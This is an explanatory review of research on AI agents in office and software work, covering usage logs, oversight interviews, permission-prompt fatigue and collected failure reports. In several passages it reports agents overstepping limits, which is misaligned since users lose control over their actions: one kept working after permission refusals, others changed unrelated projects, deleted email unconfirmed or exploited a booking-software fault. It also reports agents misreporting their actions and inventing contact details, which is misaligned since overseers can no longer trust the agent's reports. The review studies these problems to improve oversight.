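The average hides large differences between chats. The researchers compared each chat that the agent started with a similar one handled entirely by a person:

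| What happened | Share of chats | Duration | Customer rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finished alone | 35.0% | 64.6% shorter | 0.86 points lower |
| Software called in the worker because the problem was too hard for the agent | 44.1% | 19.1% longer | No clear difference |
| The worker stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | 9.5% longer | 0.52 points lower |
| Software called in the worker because the customer was frustrated | 8.6% | 40.8% longer | 0.93 points lower |

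When a worker had to take over from the agent, the chat lasted longer than if a person had handled it from the start, but the agent saved time overall because it finished about a third of the chats quickly without help. These durations include the time workers spent on repairs during the chat, which most comparisons of agents leave out. They don't measure how much of a worker's time each chat took, since workers could serve other customers while the agent wrote.

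Wang, Zhu and colleagues conclude that the timing of human intervention matters. Software usually detected a customer's frustration late in the chat, and workers then wrote fewer messages and did less to find a solution. Workers who stepped in on their own did so earlier, with better results. But these workers chose which chats to take over, and they may have picked those that were easier to rescue.

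A clerk rarely has to calm down an angry customer, so the figures for frustrated customers probably don't apply to the chair order. The extra time after a technical problem may be more relevant. A clerk who takes over a half-filled form has to find out what the agent has already done, so she could take longer than if she had filled in the whole form herself.

Workers who supervised the agent also handled their other chats 1.8 percent faster, and customers rated those chats 0.09 points higher. The workers switched away from these chats less often, apparently because the agent had taken over some of the routine ones. Standard enquiries made up only 5.8 percent of all chats, so the workers' chats overall became only 3.2 percent shorter, with no clear change in quality.

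## Usage records: what people delegate and how work is redivided

In an experiment, researchers choose the tasks, so the results can't show what people delegate when they choose for themselves. Companies that sell agents can see this in their usage logs. But most of the researchers who analysed the logs described here work for the company that sells the product.

### What people asked Comet to do

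*The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) analysed hundreds of millions of interactions with Perplexity's Comet browser from 9 July to 22 October 2025. Five of the six authors are at Perplexity, which supplied the data, and the sixth is at Harvard.

They counted a request as agentic if the agent took control of the browser or acted in another application, such as an email program, through a direct connection. A web search alone didn't count. Comet's software decides when to start the agent by predicting what the user wants. In tests of the part that controls the browser, about one in ten of the requests it classed as agentic were not, and it missed about one in ten of the requests that were agentic. The count therefore includes some requests from people who only wanted an answer.

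A second program sorted all the agentic requests from 100,000 randomly chosen agent users. It classified 55 percent as personal, 30 percent as professional and 16 percent as educational. On a test set of 1,000 requests, these labels matched the reference labels 83 percent of the time. Yang and colleagues excluded business and government accounts, so the professional share among all Comet users was probably higher.

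The most common task was help with course exercises, at 9.4 percent of requests. Summarising research information, editing documents and searching for products each made up between 6 and 7 percent. In professional use, document editing was the largest category and LinkedIn was the most common website.

The detailed figures suggest that people asked the agent to find things much more often than they asked it to commit them to anything:

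| Type of request | Included a search | Included the final step |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping for goods | 71.9% | Buying: 5% or less |
| Flights and transport | 93.4% | Booking: 9.5% |
| Lodging | 92.9% | Booking: 5.5% |
| Restaurants | 73.8% | Booking: 25.0% |
| Email | 49.1% | Sending: 9.6% |

In about a fifth of requests about goods, people asked the agent to put something in the cart. This resembles the arrangement in which the agent fills the cart and the person pays, but caution may not be the reason. Most product searches don't end in a purchase even without an agent, and a user may have ordered the item in a later request. People also delegated some important steps, asking the agent to complete an application in about two-thirds of requests about finding and applying for jobs.

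### Who used Comet, and how use changed

People in digital technology made 30 percent of the agentic requests and were 26 percent of Comet's users. Marketing and sales staff made 10.5 percent of the requests but were only 7.2 percent of users. Health and public service workers made a smaller share of requests than their share of users. In advanced manufacturing, a fifth of requests included a product search, the closest match in these records to the clerk's chair order.

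Software inferred these users' occupations from their requests instead of self-reports, so it could classify a shop owner who mostly asked about advertising as a marketer. This makes the link between occupation and type of task look stronger than it is.

Over time, people's requests shifted from travel and entertainment towards productivity, learning and careers. The share of professional use stayed stable. Educational use rose slightly, perhaps because the study ran into the autumn term and Perplexity had given students early access.

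The people who could use Comet from the first day made nine times as many agentic requests on average as those who got access in October. Some of that gap arose because the first group had about 15 weeks to make requests and the October group had about three. Assuming everyone started as soon as they had access, the early users made about 1.7 times as many requests per day. They had also paid for the most expensive subscription or come from a waiting list, so they were probably keener than most.

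### Longer tasks with Perplexity Computer

The newer *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) compares usage records from Perplexity's Computer with those from the company's ordinary search assistant. Computer is a general agent that can work across many tools and return a finished document. All four authors had worked on the Comet study.

When the same user sent a nearly identical first request to both products, Computer worked for an average of 26 minutes per session and Search for 33 seconds. This comparison holds the task constant better than most usage data can. But some users may have turned to Computer because Search had disappointed them, which would make Search look worse than it usually is.

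Computer, the agent in the study, paused for the user in 38 percent of sessions, according to a newsletter post of the same title by one of the study's authors, who writes as jeremyzyang. It asked for approval in 24.2 percent and asked an open clarifying question in 16.9 percent.

Users stopped Computer in 3.7 percent of sessions and Search in 3.4 percent, even though Computer ran for much longer. The post interprets this as a sign of trust. It could equally mean that users weren't watching, which would look the same in the log. Most of the people Pu and colleagues interviewed turned to other work while they waited.

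Yang and colleagues estimate that Computer cut the time for a task by 87 percent, from 269 minutes to 36. They counted the actions Computer took beyond searching and estimated how long an experienced person would need for each, without timing anyone. The 36 minutes appear to be the agent's 26 minutes plus an assumed 10 minutes of human oversight.

By the post's calculation, oversight could take 24 times as long before the time advantage disappeared. The effect of errors is harder to estimate because the logs don't record whether results were right. If half were wrong and users redid them by hand, the average time would rise from 36 minutes to about 170, and the saving would fall from 87 to 37 percent.

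Yang and colleagues measured quality by how dissatisfied users sounded in their next message, and found 55 percent less dissatisfaction per request with Computer. This measure captures obvious failures but can miss errors that users don't notice, such as a delivery charge the agent left out.

The time an agent saves also depends on what the person would have done without it. Suppose a manager asks an agent to compare 20 suppliers because the request takes only one sentence. An experienced buyer might need five hours for the comparison, but without the agent the manager would have phoned two suppliers she knew rather than ask a buyer. The agent has saved her perhaps 20 minutes and given her a more thorough comparison, which may or may not lead to a better choice.

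The study's own results suggest that this happens. According to the post, 23 percent of Computer requests involved a kind of work that the same users had never attempted with Search. Users also requested work outside their main occupation more often with Computer. Some of this work may have been new to them, but they may already have been doing the rest in a spreadsheet or passing it to a colleague, neither of which would appear in Perplexity's logs.

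### Codex outside programming

OpenAI's Codex began as a coding tool and is not primarily a web agent, but its usage records cover more office work than Comet's do. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compared Codex use among individuals, people with business accounts, and OpenAI's own workers. All six authors are affiliated with OpenAI, two of them as paid contractors, so the company was studying its own product and partly its own staff.

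The number of weekly users grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026, and it grew faster among people who weren't developers. The three groups still differed enormously in June:

| Measure | Individuals | Business accounts | OpenAI workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used Codex in the past 28 days, among users of ChatGPT or Codex | Under 1% | 17.3% | Almost all |
| Codex's share of the text generated by both products | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
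| Codex users who never ran two agents at once that week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |
| Codex users who used a saved skill that week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

Most requests in all three groups concerned software. Sales, marketing and recruiting staff at outside companies often used Codex to produce documents, but lawyers there had hardly adopted it. Codex generated 1.9 percent of the average legal user's AI text, compared with 26.8 percent of the average engineer's.

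OpenAI's legal and recruiting teams also barely used Codex in January. By early April it produced about 20 percent of their AI-generated text, and within another month about 75 percent. Over this period, the company ran training sessions and encouraged every department to use Codex, and its staff had no usage limits.

Outside lawyers had access to the same product, so its abilities alone can't explain the difference. Training, free use and management pressure probably explain much of it. OpenAI's staff also had an obvious reason to use OpenAI's product, and a law firm may have good reasons to keep clients' files away from an agent, so the difference doesn't prove that outside firms are missing an opportunity.

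The amount of generated text doesn't measure useful work either. The median legal worker at OpenAI generated 13 times as much text in June 2026 as in November 2025, but the team didn't necessarily review 13 times as many contracts. An agent that tries three approaches generates more text than one that succeeds on the first try.

People also delegated larger tasks over time. Johnston and colleagues had a model estimate how long an experienced person would need for each request in a small sample of individual accounts. The share of users who made at least one request estimated to take eight hours or more rose from 2.1 percent in December 2025 to 25.6 percent in May 2026. These figures count requests whether or not the agent completed them.

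The first request in a conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to involve over an hour of human work. People tended to hand over the largest piece first and refine the result afterwards.

### Parallel agents and saved instructions

Few users outside OpenAI ran several agents at once. About two-thirds never ran two at the same time during the week studied, and most of the rest never ran more than two. At OpenAI, 28.6 percent of users ran five or more at some point.

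The use of saved instructions spread more widely. In Codex, a "skill" is a reusable set of instructions, sometimes with software attached. The share of weekly users who used one rose from 5.4 percent on 1 March to 26.6 percent on 11 June. These figures include skills that come with the product, such as image generation, so the share who had written their own was much lower.

Skills that a team writes for itself matter more for how colleagues divide their work. In a purchasing department, an experienced clerk could write a skill that makes the agent compare totals including delivery and stop before submitting an order. New clerks would use it every day and benefit from what she knows about suppliers, but a mistake in her instructions would affect everyone's orders.

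### Which occupations' tasks people build agents for

People also publish the skills and tools they build for agents, and these records aren't limited to one company's customers. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 public tools that let agents, for example, search a database, send an email or control a browser. All the tools use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to other software.

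Software development and other IT work accounted for 67 percent of the tools, and the packages that mainly served such work accounted for 90 percent of downloads. Business management, finance and customer service came second, with 18 percent of the tools and 5 percent of downloads. Stein also compared occupations across several records. The Claude figures in the table cover requests that other companies' software sends to Anthropic's models.

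| Record | Computing and mathematics | Office and administrative work |
|---|---|---|
| World workforce | 1.8% | 4.8% |
| Comet requests | 30.4% | 5.0% |
| Claude requests from other software | 51.7% | 15.1% |
| Downloads of agent tools | 92.0% | 1.1% |

Computing makes up a far larger share of all three AI records than of the workforce, but the share of office work varies among them. Downloads probably underestimate office work because they count installations. A programmer who sets up a new virtual computer every day can add one each time, while a clerk who switches on a ready-made connection in a chatbot adds none. On Smithery, a platform that counts some actual use, IT tools made up 80 percent, compared with 90 percent of downloads.

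Tools that act, rather than read or analyse, rose from 27 to 65 percent of downloads between November 2024 and February 2026. Browser and computer control drove much of this increase. Stein points out that such general tools are hard to track because their purpose depends on the user. Someone might use a browser tool to test a website or to order 40 chairs, and the download count would be the same.

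In *Who Delegates to AI?*, Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026) scored 748 occupations by how closely descriptions of their tasks resembled about 888,000 skills published on the code-sharing site GitHub. Programmers scored highest, and management analysts and technical writers were also near the top. Production, planning and expediting clerks, whose work partly resembles purchasing, ranked thirteenth. Oral surgeons and roofers were among the lowest.

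Better-paid occupations scored higher among those that require a bachelor's degree or less, but lower among those that require a master's degree or more. With the availability of suitable AI tools held constant, jobs that paid twice as much scored about 0.025 higher if they required a bachelor's degree and about 0.013 lower if they required at least a master's. Neither difference is trivial, since all scores fell between 0.04 and 0.19.

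Lee and colleagues offer two explanations for the fall-off. The work may be too hard to specify in advance, or senior professionals may have more freedom to decide whether to turn their work into a procedure. A third possibility is that lawyers and doctors build agents but don't publish them on GitHub, a site for programmers. The pattern also appeared in a separate marketplace for skills, which suggests it isn't specific to GitHub. But people choose what to share there too, so selective sharing could still explain it.

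The score measures resemblance, not how much work people have delegated. It averages over every skill in the collection, so an occupation with only a few skills, all excellent, could score low. It also correlated only weakly (0.26) with how much each occupation's tasks appeared in records of Claude's use. The score is better evidence of where builders see procedures worth automating than of what happens in ordinary offices.

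### Does checking become the bottleneck?

If an agent works faster than a person can check its output, unchecked work will pile up. The top 1 percent of users at OpenAI had agents running for about 71 hours or more in an average day, counting parallel agents separately. A person who spent eight hours a day only checking that work would have less than seven minutes for each hour of it.

The median OpenAI worker's agents ran for only 2.5 hours, which leaves ample time to check their work. The median outside user ran agents only occasionally. So checking need not be the bottleneck for most people yet, although they may still choose to spend less time on it than the work requires.

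Software offers the best measurements of how AI affects output, because programmers leave records of each stage of their work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but releases of finished software by only 30 percent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match.

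Johnston and colleagues cite this research as evidence that human work at later stages still limits output. That work includes checking code, testing it with users, deciding what to build and scheduling a release. The gap between coding activity and releases therefore shows that something after coding limits releases, but it doesn't show that review is the cause. Some of the extra code may also have gone into larger releases or abandoned projects. If more releases don't lead to more downloads, faster review wouldn't solve the whole problem.

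Checking could be a smaller bottleneck in office web work than in programming. A clerk can compare a supplier, a quantity and a price with her request in a minute or two, whereas a programmer may have to work out how a change affects thousands of lines of code. The clerk also usually checks her own order, so it doesn't have to wait for a colleague.

In other ways the clerk is worse off than programmers. She can't test an order before she submits it. Programmers can often restore an earlier version of their code, but she may not be able to undo an order once the supplier has started packing the chairs. Her checks also leave no record, as programmers' reviews do, so people might not notice if checking were delaying her department's work or if she had stopped doing it.

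Apart from checking, the number of chairs the company needs may limit her output. If she can process twice as many orders, she will have time left over unless the company gives her other work, and suppliers will still take two weeks to deliver.

### Changed tasks and changed jobs

The clearest change in these records is in what people do within a task. Follow-up messages from Computer users contained more checking and more requests to extend the work than those from Search users. Johnston and colleagues describe the heaviest Codex users as delegating, monitoring and reviewing several streams of work.

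Usage logs don't show whether users' jobs have changed. They cover individual accounts rather than whole departments, and they don't include a clerk's working hours, what she does with the time she saves, or whether her employer replaces a colleague who leaves. Workers' own accounts can fill in some of this, but to measure how jobs have changed, researchers would need employers' records of who handled and approved orders before and after the agent was introduced.

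In a field experiment by Dillon and colleagues (2025), cited by Johnston and colleagues, workers who received an AI tool for email, meetings and writing saved time, especially on email. There was little evidence that the number or mix of their tasks changed, so time savings alone are not a good reason to infer that work has been redivided. The tool was an assistant, so an agent that takes over whole tasks could have a larger effect.

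Johnston and colleagues also cite an analysis of job advertisements across occupations. Employers advertised fewer jobs and asked for less skill in occupations where AI was likely to replace tasks, but they advertised more jobs and asked for more complex skills in those where people were likely to work with AI. Purchasing jobs could follow either pattern, depending on whether employers want someone to approve the agent's orders or someone who knows the suppliers well enough to correct the orders.

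## Interviews, surveys and failure reports

A usage log can show that an agent paused for approval, but not whether the person read the prompt or why she accepted it, so researchers have to ask. Most of the people they have asked build software or manage its development, and their work differs from that of, for example, a purchasing clerk. Respondents also can't report errors they never noticed. But they can describe what supervising an agent involves from day to day, which is hard to observe in an hour-long laboratory session.

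### What supervision consists of

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used agents at least weekly. The interviews date from July and August 2025, and 12 of the developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The developers described four forms of oversight:

- They set limits beforehand, for example by listing files the agent must never delete or by writing standing instructions for a project.
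- They planned with the agent and split large tasks into small ones.
- They monitored the agent live by reading its log or its reasoning, and stopped it if necessary.
- They reviewed the finished code, tested it and asked for corrections.

The interviewers asked what people did before, during and after a run, so the division into these stages partly reflects their questions. Still, much of the developers' effort came before the agent had done anything, which the common view of oversight as watching and checking leaves out.

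Developers put very different amounts of effort into setting up their agents. One called the instruction file the most important asset in a project and constantly improved it, while another used the default settings and had never explored the rest. A third could not choose the model because another team had set up the agent. A purchasing clerk would probably be in the third developer's position, with an IT department deciding what her agent may do.

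Developers planned in detail mainly to reduce review and repair later. Some wrote the hardest piece of code themselves and gave it to the agent as a starting point. Developers often couldn't tell in advance how much explanation the agent needed, or when explaining would take longer than doing the work. One described asking for a route from X to Y with a break at T. The agent might write a program that always stops at T, when the developer wanted a setting for how long the break should last.

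Developers rarely monitored agents live. Most never set out to read the agent's reasoning, and those who looked at it mostly skimmed. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the tasks were small and finished quickly. Developers instead noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Correcting an agent midway often failed, and one developer had to stop, rewrite the request and start again, which is easier with code than with a half-finished order.

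Developers reviewed agents' work most carefully when other people depended on the result. One read and approved every line of serious work, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. Reviewing was also harder because the developers had not written the code themselves. One spent quite some time working out where to change something as small as a font size. After every correction by the agent, developers felt they had to review everything again, in case it had changed something else.

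A larger study from 2026 gives a rough idea of how common these habits are. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions and oversight. Respondents could choose several answers:

| How they oversaw agents | Share of 107 respondents |
|---|---|
| Interrupted, redirected or stopped the agent when necessary | 69.2% |
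| Checked the result at the end | 52.3% |
| Set limits in advance | 50.5% |
| Let the agent run with little monitoring | 40.2% |
| Reviewed changes step by step | 30.8% |
| Watched which files the agent read | 26.2% |

People can stop an agent occasionally without watching it continuously, so the top answer does not necessarily contradict the earlier interviews. Only about three in ten respondents reviewed changes step by step. The respondents came from the researchers' contacts and online forums, so they may care more about agents than most users do.

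### Shortcuts in reviewing

The developers in the 2025 interviews could not review everything their agents produced, so they used four shortcuts.

Participants treated the agent's plan as a record of what it had done. One participant read the plan, asked for changes if he disliked something, and then ignored what the agent did until it produced a result. This works only if the agent follows the plan, and Magentic-UI's agents often didn't.

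Developers also rely on test results instead of reading the code. Several added that this depends on the quality of the tests, and one argued that people could stop reading code altogether if they took full responsibility for writing good tests. Web tasks rarely come with comparable tests.

To cope with the volume, developers skimmed summaries, file names and explanations for anything odd. They trusted the agent most on the subjects they knew least about. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works," he said. Another gave the same request to two agents and felt safer when they agreed. Agreement is some evidence that an answer is right, but two agents that read the same outdated price list will both give the wrong price.

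Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can inspect. That seems to describe the developers' situation fairly. But the interviews could not measure how many errors each shortcut lets through, so they can't show whether it is good enough.

### How people decide on permission requests

Among Salerno and colleagues' respondents, 47.7 percent said they read permission requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved them by default. Most looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges (76.6 percent) and at unexpected requests (63.6 percent).

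These answers probably make respondents look more careful than they are. In another question, 70.1 percent said they paid close attention to permissions, well above the share who said they read requests carefully. While 73.0 percent believed they fully understood what their agents did, 62.6 percent had doubts about whether agents did what they claimed. A third said they had become less careful over time.

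The interviews help explain why. One practitioner found that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool. Another worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after a series of similar requests. A third said that, with three hours to deliver something, they read nothing, tested the result and shipped it.

An analysis of 290 reports of agents damaging files suggests that the prompts are part of the problem, because people learn to approve everything when they have too little information to judge an action. If a prompt names a command but not its effect, reading it more slowly doesn't help the user judge it. The clerk would have the same difficulty with the prompt "Click at 648, 108?"

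Approvals are therefore an unreliable record of what people want. Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 93 percent of permission prompts, according to a figure cited by Salerno and colleagues. Most of those requests may well have been harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that users were careless. But a system that learned from these clicks to approve similar actions automatically could keep allowing actions that users had approved only out of fatigue. In Yan's experiment, people also approved actions they had earlier said the agent should never take.

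Practitioners were stricter when asked about types of access. Nearly all were more willing to let an agent read than do other things, and over 80 percent were more willing if it worked in an isolated environment or within clear limits. But 61.7 percent would never give an agent sensitive data, 58.9 percent email or other personal information, and 56.1 percent full administrator rights.

A programmer loses little by keeping a coding agent out of email, but a clerk who wants a web agent to compare suppliers' quotes may have to let it read her mailbox, because the quotes are there. If office workers feel the same way about email as these practitioners do, they will keep doing many useful web tasks themselves, or let agents into their email for convenience despite their reservations.

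Practitioners also cared about whether they could undo an action. One was wary of deletions and relied on backups to recover from mistakes. Salerno and colleagues suggest that a prompt should state whether an action can be undone and how. A prompt for an order, for example, might note that the supplier accepts cancellations until five o'clock. Respondents most often asked for a lasting record of the agent's activity (57.9 percent) and more precise limits on what it could do (56.1 percent). Since 42.1 percent sometimes skipped the agent's reasoning for lack of time or energy, a longer record would help mainly after something had gone wrong.

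### What users of web agents complain about

Developers' accounts mostly concern code. The closest equivalent for web agents is *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which draws on an analysis of 221 Reddit posts and interviews with 14 users of agents such as Operator and Manus.

Some agents misread the goal. One produced a survey when the user had asked for a spreadsheet, and another took the name of the drinks brand Yidiandian literally, as the Chinese for "a little bit". Other agents understood the request but took wrong steps. One chose flights on the 18th and 27th instead of the 19th and 26th, and another kept selecting the wrong column in a spreadsheet. If a user had not supplied an address, an agent might type "example" into the field.

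These errors differ in how easily a final check would catch them. A user who remembers her travel dates can see at a glance that the agent got them wrong. The user who received invented email addresses and LinkedIn details had to look each one up to discover they were false. Another user's agent ordered two items without telling him, so by the time he found out, he had an order to cancel.

Users also complained that the agents were slow. One compared navigating pages to swimming through molasses, and another said an agent had spent over two hours on something he could do in three minutes. CAPTCHAs and requests for confirmation at every step added to the wait, until some users felt they might as well do the job themselves. Newer agents have probably made the complaints about speed out of date, but developers still have to weigh the interruption of asking for confirmation against the risk of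 not asking.

Some users protected themselves by keeping confidential documents away from the agent, running it on a second device, or limiting its running time and spending. One wanted agents to wait for a person before every sensitive operation and to display the context very clearly. The practitioners in 2026 asked for something similar.

The study includes users' fears as well as actual events. Some users worried that an agent might delete their files or that its screenshots would be sold, but this doesn't mean that either happened to them. The study is most useful as a list of problems to test for, such as wrong dates and duplicate orders.

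### When a checkpoint fails or is missing

Even when the software registers a refusal, the agent may still do what the user meant to prevent. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues was debugging with Codex in a mode that required it to ask for permission. After he refused several times, the agent stopped asking but kept working. It may have found a permitted way to do the job, which is often what a user would want, but he could not tell whether the new approach respected the limit he had meant to set.

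The prompt had let him refuse a specific action but not the general approach behind it. If the clerk refuses to let her agent email a supplier, she may mean that it should use another address, or that it must not contact the supplier at all. Filling in the supplier's contact form would then be acceptable under the first meaning but not the second. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems let users specify which they mean.

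A practitioner in another interview had given an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. The agent stayed within the access it had, so no permission prompt failed. The missing checkpoint was a limit that matched the task, such as access to one project folder.

One agent deleted email although its user had told it to confirm first. The software did not enforce that instruction. If the mail program had held every deletion until the user confirmed it, the agent could have ignored the instruction without losing any messages.

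Another agent exploited a fault in a gym's booking software. Asking the user to approve the result would have helped little, because a user who wants a booking will approve one. She could object only if she knew how the agent planned to get it. Magentic-UI's questions about an action's effects on other people would be more useful, but the model that answers them also has to recognise that a series of ordinary-looking requests exploits a fault.

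For tasks that its agent cannot finish, Meta has instead tested having human callers complete them. A stranger then takes over rather than the user, and needs some of the user's information to do the job. A user who agreed to share her request with software has not necessarily agreed to share it with a person, so she would need a checkpoint before the handover as well as a report afterwards. For the chair order, a caller could ask the supplier about delivery but might also reveal the clerk's budget.

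### The failures people expect to miss

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) built a much larger collection from 163,487 posts in eight Reddit forums, dated between January 2025 and June 2026. With the help of a language model, they found 6,623 descriptions of failures and sorted them into 23 types. They excluded cases in which an agent lacked the ability to do a task, and kept those in which it handled the task in a way its user had not expected.

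The table shows eight of the types. The examples apply them to the chair order and are this reference's own.

| Type of failure | Share of descriptions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running on without progress | 15.4% | Reopens the same search page for an hour |
| Ignoring an explicit instruction | 13.0% | Leaves out delivery although the clerk asked for it |
| Departing from the expected course | 11.5% | Skips the third supplier in the agreed plan |
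| Misreporting its own actions | 10.3% | Claims to have checked a delivery date |
| Using far more resources than necessary | 9.1% | Opens 200 product pages to find one chair |
| Acting outside the task | 7.5% | Opens an account with the supplier |
| Acting without asking when it should ask | 4.2% | Submits the order |
| Asking when it should continue | 1.2% | Requests approval to scroll |

In July and August 2026, 73 experienced users of agents rated these failure types. Each person read scenarios for five types and rated, from 1 to 5, how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. Between 14 and 17 people rated each type.

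People tended to think the most serious types of failure were also the hardest to notice. The rank correlation between severity and ease of noticing was −0.61, on a scale from 1 (identical orderings) to −1 (reversed orderings). Severe failures that people expected to miss included bypassing a security control, taking a consequential action without asking, and misreporting what the agent had done. Asking for unnecessary permission was rated among the least severe.

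A user who relies on noticing that something looks wrong could gradually make an agent less safe, even if her complaints about it are accurate. An agent that asks too often irritates her immediately, which gives her a reason to loosen its permissions. The failures that might result are harder to see.

The ratings measure expectations, since nobody tested whether participants would notice the failures. People may also rate a failure as serious partly because they imagine it staying hidden. Those who had experienced a type of failure rated it easier to notice than those who merely found it plausible, but they could only report experiencing a failure they had noticed. Anyone who had missed it would have answered as if it had never happened, so the true detection rates could be lower than the ratings suggest.

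People who had experienced a failure also considered it less serious and were more willing to delegate again. Perhaps they had learned how to deal with it. One participant discarded all of an agent's changes and redid the work by hand, but still called the failure only slightly serious. However, the study recruited active users, so it probably missed people who had given up on agents because of a failure.

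### Why collected failures can't give a failure rate

Reddit posts can't be used to calculate a failure rate because they don't show how many tasks people delegated in total. One hundred reports of an agent ordering the wrong item would mean a failure rate of 10 percent if users delegated 1,000 orders, but 0.01 percent if they delegated a million. Mittal and colleagues found failures in 4,367 posts, or 2.7 percent of all posts collected, but that percentage measures how often people write about failures in forums.

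The count of reported failures is incomplete too. A failure enters the collection only if somebody notices it and posts about it, and the sorting software then recognises it. On a small test set, the software found about two-thirds of the failures that human readers had identified. Some incidents also appear more than once. In the web-agent collection, two posts report the same incident, in which an agent left a coding demonstration to look at photos of Yellowstone National Park.

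A collection of failure reports can even make the rarer failure look more common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents get stuck in 100 tasks and choose a needlessly expensive offer in 300. Users notice 90 percent of the stuck agents but only 10 percent of the bad offers, and they report about one in ten of the failures they notice to a forum. The forum would then contain about nine reports of stuck agents and three of bad offers, although bad offers were three times as common.

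Mittal and colleagues found that how often a type of failure appeared on Reddit had almost no relation to how many participants had experienced it (a rank correlation of 0.03). Participants' memory was also a poor guide. When asked to recall a failure without help, only 36 of the 73 described a specific one. None mentioned excessive flattery or apology, although 13 of the 16 people who later rated that type had experienced it.

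Asking people about each type of failure in turn is more informative, but it still doesn't give a rate per task. Eleven of 17 participants had seen an agent keep running without making progress, but someone who had seen this once in 1,000 tasks counted the same as someone who saw it every morning.

Trends in the reports have the same weakness. Failures to follow instructions or plans fell from 31 to 21 percent of descriptions over the 18 months, perhaps because models improved. The share would also have fallen if these failures had stayed just as common but people had begun delegating longer tasks and complaining more about agents that never finished. The collection is valuable for showing what can go wrong, including failures a test designer might not have thought of. To measure how often failures happen, researchers need complete records of tasks with checked results, as in the automated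 tests.

### Who answers for the result

Workers expect to take the blame when an agent's mistake gets through. Ulloa, Butler and colleagues surveyed 885 product managers at Microsoft and interviewed 15 of them for *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI* (2025). Product managers decide what a software product should do and coordinate the people who build it, so delegating is part of their job. The study ran from April to June 2025 and covers generative AI in general, with documents and meeting notes as typical tasks.

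Product managers willingly delegated formatting and meeting summaries but were more reluctant to delegate specifications and other work they had to answer for. One had delegated a newsletter but noted that its mistakes still reflected on him because it appeared under his name. Another could not trust AI with information whose errors would have consequences unless he could quickly validate it. A third said that "accountability must not be delegated to non-human actors."

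They gave a practical reason for this. One said that a person who makes a terrible mistake may go to jail, but an AI doesn't care. The threat of blame gives people a reason to check, as in Huang and colleagues' model. This threat works less well if the person who delegates can pass the checking to someone else. One product manager described colleagues who had clearly submitted AI output without revising it, which left her to fix it. Similarly, if a clerk enters an offer without checking it, the accounts department may end up checking it when the invoice arrives.

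Some people kept tasks because they valued doing the work themselves, not only because they were accountable for it. A former journalist did not want to dilute his writing voice, even though this meant that AI saved him no time. Another person took pride in written communication as a craft. Others felt less satisfied when they had not done the thinking themselves. An employee who refuses to delegate a task may therefore like doing it, or consider it the part of her job that she is good at, so her employer shouldn't assume that she mistrusts the software.

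### Skill, and whether the work gets easier

Some product managers feared that delegation would weaken their skills. One worried about a future in which AI systems talked to each other and product managers no longer developed judgement about products. Another feared that middle positions would disappear, leaving senior managers at the top and, at the bottom, data-entry staff who had no way to advance. Bainbridge had a similar worry about plant operators.

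Others had gained abilities. One used AI to write database queries that he could not have written alone, and another built a working prototype in under two hours instead of one or two days. About 12 percent of the product managers who managed no staff used AI for prototypes or code, work that engineers had usually done. But a person who can now produce a query with AI may still be unable to tell when it counts the wrong customers. The interviews record people's hopes and fears, but measuring lost skill would require testing the same workers over several years.

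Most respondents were positive about AI's effect on their work. Among those without staff, 81 percent agreed that it often saved time and 72 percent believed that it improved quality, but 56 percent said their work required no less effort. Time saved on a first draft may go into checking it or into more drafts, but the survey doesn't show which.

Microsoft is also an unusual place to ask people about AI, because it sells AI tools, encourages its staff to use them and gives them early access. A quarter of the managers reported pressure from their leaders to use AI more, and one participant complained that colleagues were advertising trivial uses of it to appear relevant. Even participants' reports of how often they used AI were imprecise. When Ulloa and colleagues compared these reports with logs of Microsoft Copilot use, the rank correlation was only 0.37, perhaps partly because some participants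 also used other tools.

Companies' own reports show a similar gap between use and benefit. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, 40 percent of firms with revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37 percent. The answers are self-reported, and executives who have just bought agents have some reason to describe a trial as a rollout. Some benefits may also not show up in earnings, for example if an agent saves a purchasing department ten hours a week and the staff use that time to answer suppliers sooner.
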